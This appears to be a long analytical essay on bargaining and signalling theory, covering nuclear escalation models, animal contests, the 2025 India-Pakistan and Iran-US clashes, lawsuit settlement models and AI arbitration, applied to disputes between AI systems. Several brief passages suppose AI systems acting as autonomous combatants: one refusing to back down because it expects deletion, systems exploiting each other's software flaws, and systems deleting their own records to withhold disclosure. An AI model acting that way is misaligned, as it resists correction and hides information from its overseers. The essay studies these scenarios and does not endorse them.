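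Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes the assumption that more force always means more risk. Accidents and misunderstandings take time to happen, so a short, one-sided war may be safer than a long, even one. In Schram's model, the chance that a limited war becomes nuclear is:

*n* × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (α + *n* × *p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the defender's chance of winning the limited war, *n* is the rate at which accidents turn wars nuclear, and α reflects how quickly wars end by ordinary means. With the values Schram uses for one graph (*n* = 0.04 and α = 0.1), a war that each side is equally likely to win has a 9% chance of becoming nuclear. If the defender sends enough troops to win 90% of the time, that chance falls to about 3.5%.

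Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops into Hungary in November 1956 and crushed the revolution in about a week, despite the danger of a clash with the West. When his son later asked why the Americans hadn't intervened, Khrushchev replied that possibly "they simply did not have time". Schram concedes that governments have many reasons to end a revolution quickly. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a massive first blow would frighten the enemy into escalating, so it can't show that overwhelming force is generally safer.

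### What a weaker side can't afford to copy

What B learns from a strike depends on which types of A would have launched it. Suppose A would get 20 more in a settlement if B believed A was resolute. If a resolute A would lose 15 by striking and an irresolute A would lose 25, only the resolute type gains from striking, so the strike is a reliable signal. If each type would lose only 5, both will strike and B learns nothing.

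Schram finds that a defender can show its resolve without fighting, by building up its forces. If the prize is worth 100 to a resolute defender and 40 to an irresolute one, an irresolute defender gains nothing by spending 40 on troops to keep it. A challenger that sees this much spending can therefore infer that the defender is resolute and leave it alone. In Powell's model, the defender signals resolve by raising the risk of nuclear war, which harms the defender only if war breaks out. Irresolute defenders would copy this signal if it never led to war, so it works only if the sides sometimes fight.

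By this test, a telegraphed strike, in which the attacker warns the enemy beforehand, is a poor signal of resolve. The warning lets the enemy move its people to safety, which makes harsh retaliation less likely, so the attacker risks less. Even a government that badly wants to avoid war might be glad to launch such a strike. The strike can still show that the attacker's missiles have the range to reach the target, but if the enemy shoots most of them down, neither side learns how a surprise attack would have gone.

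Attackers also try to stay below the threshold at which the enemy would escalate. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes limits on where a nuclear power fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses and how long it fights. These limits make accidents less likely and reassure the enemy that its survival isn't at stake. But the attacker must still inflict a real defeat, or the enemy can refuse to concede. The attacker also needs nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so that the enemy would rather concede than escalate. According to the article, opportunities to win this way are likely to be rare, because limiting a war also makes it harder to win.

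A win under such limits is strong evidence of capability, since a weaker army would probably have failed. A defeat is harder to interpret, because the restrictions alone may have caused it. The strike is also weak evidence of resolve if the attacker chose it because it was safe.

The victim of a hidden cyberattack learns nothing about the attacker from it, and may even become less certain of its own strength. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models such an attack, inspired by Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Engineers who don't suspect sabotage may blame their own designs, and their government may then underestimate what it could achieve. If the attacker claims responsibility, the victim learns what the attacker can do, but it also knows to look for the flaw.

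### How animals measure each other

Animals can't negotiate a settlement, but many fight in graded steps, and biologists can stage and time the fights. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed that animals of the same species seldom injure each other badly because they follow a "retaliator" strategy, beginning with harmless displays and fighting dangerously only if the opponent does. According to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), Price knew the Cold War literature on deterrence well, and the idea seems to have come from work like Schelling's.

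Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar's sequential assessment game (1983) instead explains limited fighting as a way for animals to compare their strength. Each exchange of displays or blows gives both animals a rough estimate of which is stronger, and one gives up when it is confident enough that it is the weaker. This takes longer when the two are closely matched, as in the earlier battle count. The rivals start with displays that take little effort or risk but reveal little, and move on to more demanding and informative behaviour only if the displays don't settle the contest.

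*Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* tests the model on a small freshwater fish. The heavier fish in each pair weighed anywhere from 2% more than the lighter one to nearly five times as much. As predicted, the fights went from displaying side-on to biting, then to wrestling mouth to mouth, and finally to circling. More uneven pairs had shorter fights. But if a pair went on to the next step, the time it had spent on the previous one didn't depend on the difference in weight. This suggests that uneven fights were short because they ended at an early step, not because the fish rushed through the steps. The steps overlapped somewhat, so the sequence was less tidy than in the model.

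Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, found a similar pattern in another cichlid. Pairs were more likely to go from beating their tails to wrestling when their weights were close. But even closely matched rivals often stop early. *Allometry and Fighting Behaviour of a Dimorphic Stag Beetle Cyclommatus mniszechi* describes 55 fights between beetles of similar size. Only 14 reached the more aggressive "tussle" stage, and none caused a visible injury.

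Short fights between unequal animals don't prove that the rivals assess each other, because each might fight until it reaches its own limit, which a weaker animal would reach sooner. In *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale*, the larger fish won 20 of 25 fights, and fights were shorter when the difference in size was bigger. All three models the study compares predict this. Fights were also shorter when the larger fish was bigger, even allowing for the size of the smaller one, which is better evidence against the simplest endurance model. Leimar and McNamara consider it unsettled how much animals learn about their opponent and how much about their own condition.

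Signals of strength are also better established than signals of resolve. A weak red deer can't roar like a strong one, but a deer with little interest in winning could threaten as fiercely as one that cared a lot. Early theorists therefore expected such threats to reveal nothing about resolve. Enquist later argued that a bluffing animal might provoke a highly motivated opponent into attacking, and that this risk would be enough to deter bluffing.

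Animals do fight to the death when the loser would gain little by surviving. Newly emerged honeybee queens do so because only one of them can inherit the colony. Leimar and McNamara conclude that how dangerously an animal fights depends more on what it could still gain after losing than on the threat of retaliation. An AI system that expected its rival to delete it after a defeat would likewise have no reason to back down, even with clear evidence that it was weaker, unless the rival could credibly promise to spare it.

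### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. It said that the sites were militant camps, that it had spared Pakistan's armed forces and that the attack was "non-escalatory". India showed that it could hit targets deep inside Pakistan and was willing to attack a nuclear-armed neighbour.

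Pakistan's air force shot down several Indian aircraft that night. An Indian defence attaché later said that India lost them because its political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military bases and air defences. The Indian embassy said that reports had taken his remarks out of context. If the attaché was right, the limits meant to contain the conflict also led to Pakistan's main success, and the losses were ambiguous evidence of how the two air forces would do in a larger war.

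Pakistan responded to the first attack, and the two countries exchanged drone and missile attacks. On 10 May, India struck air bases, including one near Pakistan's military headquarters, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said that no meeting was scheduled. Whatever its purpose, the announcement drew attention to the risk of nuclear war. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire that day, after the United States and other countries had intervened.

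Both governments claimed victory, Pakistan citing the aircraft it had shot down and India the bases it had hit. India's top military officer said the air force had corrected its tactics after the first night and flown again within days, so Pakistan's early success did not reliably predict the next battle. Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India had only paused its operations. The fighting stopped without settling the dispute over Kashmir or showing clearly which side would win a longer war.

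### Iran and the United States after June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving notice of the attack. Iran said it had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. American and Qatari defences stopped nearly all of the missiles, and nobody died.

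President Trump called the attack "very weak" and thanked Iran for the warning. Within hours, he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran. The attack may have helped end the exchange because it let Iran say it had retaliated without forcing the United States to respond. But it was poor evidence of Iran's resolve, since a government desperate to avoid a larger war could have done the same.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at several Gulf states that hosted American forces. Iran's mild response in 2025 may have made the second attack look safer than it was. But Israel and the United States also had other reasons to attack, including Iran's nuclear programme. We can't tell from one case how much Iran's earlier restraint mattered.

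### Capabilities that lose their value when shown

Unlike a tank, a secret way into an enemy's computers may stop working once the enemy has seen it, because the enemy can repair the flaw. In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), the political scientist Austin Long explains that the value of such a capability may then fall to zero.

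Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that proving such a capability may show the enemy what to fix. Japan had the same problem with its plan of attack in 1904. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that a state is more willing to reveal a secret capability if it could replace it and if the enemy may struggle to counter it:

| | The enemy could fix the weakness quickly | The fix would take years |
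|---|---|---|
| No substitute for the capability | Hide it | Depends on the case |
| One of several that do the same job | Depends on the case | Reveal it |

Their main case is the American tracking of Soviet submarines. In the 1960s, the United States had no comparable source of warning of a Soviet attack and thought the Soviets could easily make tracking harder, so it kept its methods secret. After a spy ring revealed these methods, the Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered much of its ability to find the submarines and believed that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter ones. American officials then spoke openly about this ability, hoping to discourage the Soviets from competing.

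A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests convincing rivals that a missile can hit ships at a certain range while keeping its technical details secret. Green and Long think the United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology worked but fed them false information about how. This is harder with a software flaw, because if A shuts down B's power grid for a minute, B can search its records to find out how A got in.

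AI systems might find many such flaws in each other's software. They might also repair them within minutes, which would put more of their capabilities in the top left of the table. A single demonstration can still be a good signal if A knows of more flaws in B's software than it needs. Suppose revealing one would gain A 6 in a settlement. If A knows of only one flaw, worth 10 in a war, A should keep it hidden. If A knows of 20 interchangeable flaws, it loses almost nothing by revealing one, so B can infer that A probably knows of more.

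B can't be sure, though. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen lists compensating for weakness on the battlefield among the reasons states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis. An AI system that was losing might likewise exploit the last flaw it knew of and hope that B took it for one of many. B might also study the flaw it had seen and find the rest.

Even a convincing demonstration may not lead to a lasting settlement. Long warns that an enemy can back down in a crisis, fix the weaknesses it has seen and return to the dispute two years later. Suppose a flaw on B's side raises A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by going to war. Before repairing the flaw, B would concede up to 70. Afterwards, B would rather fight than let A keep more than 50, so it would have reason to break an earlier deal that gave A 60.

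This is a commitment problem that A creates by proving its strength. To avoid it, A would need to receive an irreversible concession from B before B finished the repair. It would also help if A could prove the capability without exposing the flaw, in a way B could check.

### When an enemy takes restraint for weakness

An enemy may take a limited strike as a sign that the attacker is afraid to do more. This objection is partly right, because irresolute governments probably choose mild responses more often than resolute ones. Suppose an irresolute A would respond mildly to a provocation 90% of the time and a resolute A 60% of the time. A mild response then multiplies the odds that A is irresolute by 1.5, as much as one battle changed the odds in the earlier 60–40 example. If B treated five mild responses as independent evidence, together they would multiply the odds by 7.6.

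But the responses aren't separate evidence if A has the same reason to hold back each time. In Powell's model, even a resolute challenger uses little force when using more would sharply increase the risk of nuclear war, or when it expects the defender to be resolute. If B knows that A is in this position, it should learn little from A's restraint, even when A repeats it. If B doesn't know, A may be safer combining a mild strike with evidence of what it could have done instead.

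Using more force to avoid looking weak can be dangerous. In Schram's model, extra force reduces the risk of accidents only if it makes the war more one-sided. If it brings a weaker side closer to equality, the war lasts longer and accidents become more likely. An enemy that fears for its survival may also escalate deliberately. Limits on targets and territory can help prevent this.

AI systems could announce such limits before a dispute began, for example by promising never to attack hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons. If A then spared these targets, B would have less reason to think A had become less willing to fight. But announcing an upper limit on retaliation could encourage B to attack whenever it expected to gain more than it would lose from the maximum retaliation. A could avoid this by ruling out certain targets without saying how hard it would hit the others.

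## Lawsuits that settle before trial as a model for disputes between AI systems

Like a war, a trial is an expensive way to reach a result that the two sides could have agreed on beforehand. If a court is going to award the plaintiff (the side that sues) 60 of the 100 in dispute, the defendant could pay 60 at the start and save both sides their lawyers' fees. To explain why parties sometimes fail to settle, economists use much the same models that political scientists use for war, and they have far more cases to test the models on.

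About two thirds of lawsuits in the United States settle, according to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025). Judges decide many of the others without a trial, so the settlement rate is lower than the 99% that some researchers once inferred from a trial rate of about 1%. Outside the United States the settlement rate is often 20% or lower, so having a court available doesn't guarantee that people will settle.

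### Different forecasts of the verdict

In the early 1970s, William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner explained trials by the two sides' different forecasts. In their model, a case goes to trial when:

*P*<sub>p</sub> − *P*<sub>d</sub> > (*C* − *S*) ÷ *J*

Here *P*<sub>p</sub> and *P*<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and *J* is the sum at stake. *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and *S* is their combined cost of settling. If the stake is 100, a trial costs each side 10 and settling costs nothing, the plaintiff's estimate must exceed the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points for the case to go to trial. The threshold was the same in the earlier war example, where fighting also cost each side 10.

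*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1982) added an explanation of where the estimates come from. Suppose a defendant is liable if it took less care than the law requires. Each side estimates, with random error, how far the defendant's care fell below or exceeded that standard. If the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly on the borderline, it puts its chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to itself puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial.

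If the plaintiff thinks its case is two standard deviations short of the borderline, the same disagreement about the facts produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1% for its chance of winning, a gap too small to justify a trial. Most cases that reach trial are therefore close. Priest and Klein predicted that as forecasts become more accurate, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, whatever the law is, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. By the same reasoning, AI systems that forecast well might seldom need a judgment, and when they did, each side would have about an even chance of winning.

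### When only the defendant knows

In the model just described, the parties settle whenever there is a deal both prefer to a trial. Klerman and Lee point out that this is a strong assumption. Bebchuk (1984) showed in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* how parties can miss such a deal when one knows more than the other.

Suppose the defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, perhaps because it has read its own safety records. The plaintiff knows only that the chance is between 20% and 80%, with every value equally likely. The stake is again 100, a trial costs each side 10, and the plaintiff makes one final demand. A defendant with a 60% chance of losing expects a trial to cost it 60 + 10 = 70, so it will pay any demand up to 70. The plaintiff's choices look like this:

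| Plaintiff's demand | Share of defendants that accept | Plaintiff's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 30 |
| 50 | 67% | 40 |
| 70 | 33% | 43.3 |
| 80 | 17% | 42.5 |

The plaintiff finds its best demand, 70, the same way side A does in Fey's model of war. If it asked for 71 instead, it would on average gain 0.33 from the defendants that still accept and lose 0.33 from extra trials.

Two thirds of these cases go to trial, although every case had a deal that both sides would have preferred. Each trial uses up 20, so the average loss is 13.3 per dispute.

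Now suppose the plaintiff knows its chance of winning is between 40% and 60%. Its best demand is 50, and every defendant accepts, because even the one with the strongest case expects to lose 40 in damages and 10 in trial costs. In this example, no case goes to trial if the plaintiff's range is at most 20 points wide, which equals the two sides' combined trial costs as a percentage of the stake.

A crude test that showed only whether the plaintiff's chance of winning was in the bottom, middle or top third of the original range would be enough to prevent every trial. The plaintiff would demand 30, 50 or 70 depending on the result, and would get 50 on average instead of 43.3. No defendant would pay more than before. For two AI systems in this position, even a rough preview of the judgment would be worth having if it was reliable and cost less than 13.3 in total.

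### A demand that gives the answer away

Sometimes the side with the private information makes the demand. *Settlement and Litigation Under Alternative Legal Systems*, by Reinganum and Wilde, analyses a model in which the plaintiff knows the size of its damages and the defendant knows only the range. The model has an equilibrium in which the defendant can work out the true damages from the plaintiff's demand. The plaintiff here is signalling, whereas the plaintiff in Bebchuk's example was screening.

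Trials still happen, because a defendant that paid every demand would encourage every plaintiff to exaggerate. Suppose the court would award the plaintiff its true damages, which are somewhere between 20 and 80, and a trial again costs each side 10. Each plaintiff demands its damages plus 10, the most that the defendant would pay to avoid a trial. To keep the plaintiffs honest, the defendant has to refuse a demand of *D* with probability:

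1 − *e*<sup>−(*D* − 30)/20</sup>

The defendant accepts every demand for 30, but refuses 63% of demands for 50 and 95% of demands for 90. If all levels of damage are equally likely, 68% of cases go to trial, almost the same share as in Bebchuk's example. But here the defendant knows before each trial exactly what the court will award, so it learns nothing from the trials. It goes to trial only because plaintiffs would otherwise stop telling the truth about their damages.

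### Which disputes reach trial

The models differ on which cases go to trial. In Bebchuk's example, the defendants that expect to lose settle, so plaintiffs win only 40% of trials, compared with 50% if every case had gone to trial. Priest and Klein instead expect the close cases to go to trial.

The best evidence comes from studies that include the details of settled cases. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that settled. According to Klerman and Lee, 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. This is what Bebchuk's model predicts if doctors know whether they made a mistake. But doctors also have another reason to settle claims that the patient would probably win, which is to protect their reputations.

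Klerman found an older test in thirteenth-century England, where crime victims could prosecute privately and then settle. At some point judges stopped accepting the settlements and asked juries for verdicts anyway. The parties did not expect this at first, so the verdicts show how the settled cases would have ended. They differed sharply from the verdicts in contested cases.

In a study of New York injury cases by Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee, the average settlement was almost the same as the average award that plaintiffs could have expected at trial, which suggests that the cases that settled differed little from those that were tried. Joel Waldfogel found that plaintiffs won close to half of their trials in the types of cases that seldom went to trial, and that their win rate varied widely in other types. This supports Priest and Klein's 50% prediction, though Klerman and Lee think that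 too few cases settle for it to describe most real courts.

Whichever model is right, the disputes that people fight out are a poor sample of all their disputes. Someone who studied only the conflicts that AI systems failed to settle might therefore conclude that the systems were worse at reaching agreements, or more evenly matched, than they really were.

### Discovery and voluntary disclosure

In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before the trial, a process called discovery. A judge can punish a party that refuses. In Bebchuk's example, every case would settle if discovery let the plaintiff narrow its estimate to a range of 20 points. But the two sides would still be worse off than without discovery if searching the files cost them more than 13.3 per dispute.

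A defendant with good records has a reason to show them without a court order. Suppose that once both sides know the plaintiff's chance of winning, they split the savings from avoiding trial equally, so that a defendant who proves the chance is 20% pays 20. Going to trial would cost that defendant 30 on average. Once the defendants with the strongest cases have shown their records, the plaintiff infers that those who stay silent have weaker cases and demands more from them. This gives the defendants with the next strongest cases a reason to disclose too, and so on, until only a defendant with the very weakest case has nothing to gain from disclosing.

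Lawsuits can still go to trial if some parties can't prove what they know. Steven Shavell's *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (1989) studies plaintiffs who know how much they have lost. Plaintiffs with large losses prove them if they can, while those with small losses stay silent. The defendant can't tell which silent plaintiffs have small losses and which just lack proof, so it makes them all the same offer, which is good enough for a small loss. The plaintiffs who go to trial are those who have lost a lot and can't show it.

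Discovery reduces this problem by taking away the choice to stay silent, but no order can produce proof that doesn't exist.

### Waiting until the courthouse steps

Many parties don't settle until just before trial. Kathryn Spier's *The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation* (1992) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on stubbornness or busy lawyers.

Suppose the plaintiff in Bebchuk's example can make two demands before the trial, and waiting for the second costs nothing. It first demands 70, hoping that every defendant with at least a 60% chance of losing will pay. If a defendant refuses, the plaintiff concludes that the defendant's chance of losing is below 60%, and its best second demand is then only 50. But a defendant that expects the lower demand will refuse to pay 70 and wait. The first demand therefore achieves nothing, and the plaintiff does best to make its real demand at the last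 moment, when it can no longer offer a lower one. If lawyers' fees also add up during the negotiations, Spier finds that many cases settle at the beginning and many at the end, with few in between.

In a war, refusing an offer usually means another round of fighting, so screening can begin earlier than in a lawsuit, where the closest equivalent to fighting is the trial itself. Daughety and Reinganum (2012) note in *Settlement* that once a trial is under way, the parties have already spent part of the money that a settlement could have saved, so they have less and less reason to agree.

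Models of settlement usually include a last chance to negotiate, because a case eventually gets a court date. AI systems that wanted to settle quickly could likewise set an early date for judgment. They could also charge each side a fee for every offer it refused, which would give a defendant with a weak case a reason not to wait. Both sides would need to believe that neither could get the date postponed or the fee refunded.

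### Cheap previews of a trial

From the late 1970s, American lawyers and judges tried to show parties the likely verdict without a full trial. In a mini-trial, the lawyers present short versions of their cases to senior managers from both companies, who then negotiate. In a summary jury trial, real jurors hear the lawyers summarise the evidence, usually within a day, and give a non-binding verdict. In early neutral evaluation, an experienced lawyer with no stake in the case hears both sides soon after the suit begins and tells them how it will probably end.

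All three seem well suited to the problem in Bebchuk's example, where a crude test was enough. But in a 1996 evaluation of mediation and early neutral evaluation in six federal trial courts, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found no strong statistical evidence that the programmes made cases shorter or cheaper, or that lawyers thought the process fairer. The only clear difference was that more of the cases in the programmes ended with a payment.

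Posner, by then a federal judge, had raised doubts about summary jury trials in 1986. He saw no good evidence that they saved the courts time. If a case would have settled anyway, the summary trial only adds expense. And when the verdict depends on whether jurors believe a witness, a lawyer's summary of the evidence predicts it poorly.

Bebchuk's model suggests another reason for the weak results. The plaintiff is uncertain about something the defendant knows, so a preview can reduce that uncertainty only if it includes that information. A defendant with a bad safety record won't volunteer it to a mock jury. A defendant with very strong evidence may also hold it back, if it expects the evidence to have more effect when the plaintiff has no time to prepare an answer. A preview based only on what both sides already know can correct a mistaken forecast but can't reveal what one side is hiding.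 The same limit would apply to a simulated war as a preview of a real one.

RAND's evaluation covered only certain programmes, some of which may have started too late in the case or been too brief to matter. Its results are still a reason not to assume that showing parties a forecast will make them settle.

### The same file and two forecasts

In the 1990s, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues tested whether people with identical information would make the same forecast. They gave pairs of students the same file from a Texas lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a real judge who had read the same file had awarded, and could earn a bonus for guessing accurately.

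The students who played the plaintiff guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those who played the defendant. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle. Neither side had private information about the case, and the students had a reason to be accurate, but each side still read the file in its own favour.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some pairs learned which side they were on only after reading the case file. Only 6% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. So the bias seems to arise largely during reading, when people notice and remember the evidence that helps them. Warning people about the bias did little good. They expected it in their opponent but didn't change their own forecast. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, and in one experiment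 cut the failure rate from 35% to 4%.

The participants were students with small sums at stake, and real litigants have lawyers. But the results are hard to reconcile with the common priors that Fearon's explanation of war assumes. They also mean that full disclosure may not be enough for a settlement.

An AI system might be able to use the first remedy by having a copy of itself read the evidence and forecast the judgment without being told which side the system represents. That should remove any bias that comes from reading with a side in mind, but not bias that comes from training, for example if a company had trained its system to assess the company's conduct favorably.

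### AI arbitrators in 2026

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts normally enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association, the largest private arbitration provider in the United States, has offered an "AI arbitrator" since November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, and its developers trained it on awards from the association's past construction cases.

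In spite of its name, the system doesn't decide anything. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and each party checks the summary and can correct it.
2. The AI analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can send it comments.
3. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it as needed, makes the final decision and issues the award.

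Both parties must agree to use the system. They see the summaries but not the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed. The arbitrator may defer to a well-written draft more than anyone intended.

The association puts the savings at 20–25% of the time and 35–45% of the cost. There is little evidence for these figures yet. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the system hadn't produced any awards, partly because both sides have to consent.

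If the savings are real, they may lead more disputes to reach a decision. Suppose each side's costs in Bebchuk's example fell by 40%, from 10 to 6. The plaintiff would have less to lose from a refusal, so it would raise its demand from 70 to 74, and the share of cases that go to a decision would rise from 67% to 80%. The average combined costs per dispute would still fall, from 13.3 to 9.6. For AI systems as well, a way to judge disputes that uses fewer resources could reduce waste while increasing the number of judgments.

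In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a Resolution Simulator, which predicts how an arbitrator would decide a construction dispute. It is a modern version of early neutral evaluation, except that one party uses it alone and supplies all the material. It could persuade an overconfident plaintiff that its best arguments are weak. But it has no access to the other side's secrets, and a party that gives it an incomplete account may become more confident.

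Courts have so far insisted that a human make the decision. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an award by a human arbitrator who had used an AI tool, apparently the first time a court had annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) explains that the arbitrator had dismissed a clinic's claim for C$1.2 million and that every legal source he cited was fictitious. He said that he had written the reasoning himself and then asked the tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. The court concluded that he had handed his decision over to the tool. It didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it left open the possibility that an award could stand if AI played only a small part in it.

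Three months later, in a South African case about which school two children should attend, Justice Ingrid Opperman wrote that "judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent". *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) argues that AI can have a larger role in arbitration than in court, because arbitration rests on consent and the parties can knowingly agree to that role.

How much larger depends on the country. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. In the United States, courts might not enforce an award that no human had signed off on, according to the law professor Amy Schmitz in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). But the federal arbitration law, which dates from 1925, requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, so one could also argue that they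 should enforce such an award.

A California bill, SB 574, is stricter. Under the bill, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, ComplexDiscovery reports, though the bill does not specify what happens to the award if one does. In *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), Reed Smith interpreted an early draft as ruling out the association's AI arbitrator in California. The association could reply that a human makes every decision, and whether the bill rules the system out may depend on whether analysing the issues counts as part of deciding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of AI laws on 30 September 2026, which include limits on AI in the practice of law, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*. SB 574 is probably among them.

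### What a court can do that AI systems can't count on

All of these procedures depend on a state that is stronger than either party. If two companies' AI agents disagree about a contract, a court can handle the dispute much like any other commercial case. It can order the companies to hand over the agents' records and to pay, whatever the agents prefer. Milo mentions an American court that ordered a party to disclose the prompts an expert used to select documents with an AI tool.

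Lawsuits are a much weaker model for disputes between AI systems that no court can control. A judge can compel a defendant to produce its safety records, but a system that keeps its own files, or could delete them first, would disclose only what it chose to. Most models of settlement also assume that the court learns the truth at trial and awards exactly what the plaintiff deserves. A war, by contrast, shows which side is stronger, though its outcome also depends a good deal on luck, and it does not tend to favour the side with the better claim.

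A settlement also normally prevents the plaintiff from suing again over the same claim. A defendant that pays 70 reveals that it has a weak case, but the plaintiff can't normally use that to get more. Fearon's weak rebels had no such protection, so they couldn't safely accept a modest offer. AI systems that can't hold each other to a settlement would face the same problem, even if they copied court procedures closely.

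A tribunal with no power to enforce its awards couldn't simply decide who was right, either. Suppose it concludes that A deserves 90 in the first war example, where the bargaining range ran from 50 to 70. B will ignore the award, because it expects 30 from fighting and would get only 10 by obeying. The award has to fall within the bargaining range, and the tribunal can find that range only if it knows how strong both sides are and how much damage a war would do to each, but it can't make either side prove these things.

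## How AI systems could show each other their strength without fighting

A tribunal that can't make two AI systems prove how strong they are could still find terms both would accept if they chose to prove it themselves. Clifton, with co-authors Martin and DiGiovanni, raised a hopeful argument of this kind in 2022. It has three premises:

1. An AI system is software, so it can give its opponent a copy of itself to examine.
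2. By examining the copy, the opponent can learn how strong the system is, how much it would mind fighting and which promises it is bound to keep.
3. Private information and commitment problems are what make rational parties fight, so two systems that know all this about each other will settle.

Clifton and his co-authors doubt all three. A system that spent months making itself readable might fall behind a rival that spent them on weapons. AI systems might also become able to start a destructive war before they can examine an opponent's code. And a system's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that the only way to discover it is to run computationally demanding simulations of what the system would do.

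The third premise also leaves out incompatible commitments, which two systems can make even when they know each other's strength. Clifton suggests that they could agree in advance to bargain again whenever their first commitments clash, though their new positions might clash too.

### Why silence marks the weak

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. A strong B would win 60% of the time and a weak B 30%, so a strong B expects 50 from war and a weak B expects 20. A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is strong, and it makes one offer.

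If A offers 50, both types accept and A keeps 50. If it offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A gets 30. The low offer gives A 60 on average, so A makes it and risks war 40% of the time. In general, A makes the low offer when it puts the chance that B is strong below:

(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>) ÷ (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)

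Here *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> are a strong and a weak B's chances of winning, and the threshold is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

Suppose B can prove its strength. A strong B loses nothing by doing so, because A will then offer it 50, and it gains if A adds even one point to be sure of peace. A can infer that a B that offers no proof is weak and offer it 20, so neither type of B fights. Economists call this unravelling. The same reasoning led defendants with good records to open their files before a trial.

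### When the strong stay silent

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) reviews the conditions under which unravelling fails. One is that disclosure itself lowers the discloser's payoff. If B loses 5 by proving its strength, a strong B that does so ends up with 45, because A has no reason to offer more than 50 afterwards, so B would rather fight. A would willingly make up the 5, since peace with a strong B leaves it 20 better off than war, but it would have to commit to this before B disclosed anything.

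Unravelling also fails if A isn't sure that B could prove its strength. Suppose half of strong Bs have no proof that A can check. A silent B then has a 25% chance of being strong, so A offers it 20. As a result, 20% of disputes end in war, which is still half as many as with no disclosure.

But a limited ability to prove strength can also cause war. If A starts out 70% sure that B is strong, and no B can prove its strength, A offers every B 50 and there is no war. If half of strong Bs can prove their strength, the chance that a silent B is strong falls to 54%. A then offers silent Bs only 20, and the strong ones among them fight, which happens in 35% of disputes. Clifton similarly warns that small improvements in disclosure or commitment could make conflict between AI systems worse, even if perfect disclosure and commitment would end it.

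The most serious obstacle for AI systems may be that disclosure helps the opponent to attack. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, B has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who measure B's strength will also see where it is. Suppose that if A hits the weak point, A gains 8 and B loses 25, but if A hits the wrong place, A loses 12. A won't guess, because it would lose 2 on average. But if a strong B lets the inspectors in, A offers 50 and then attacks the weak point, which leaves B with 25. B does better to keep the inspectors out and fight, which gives it 50.

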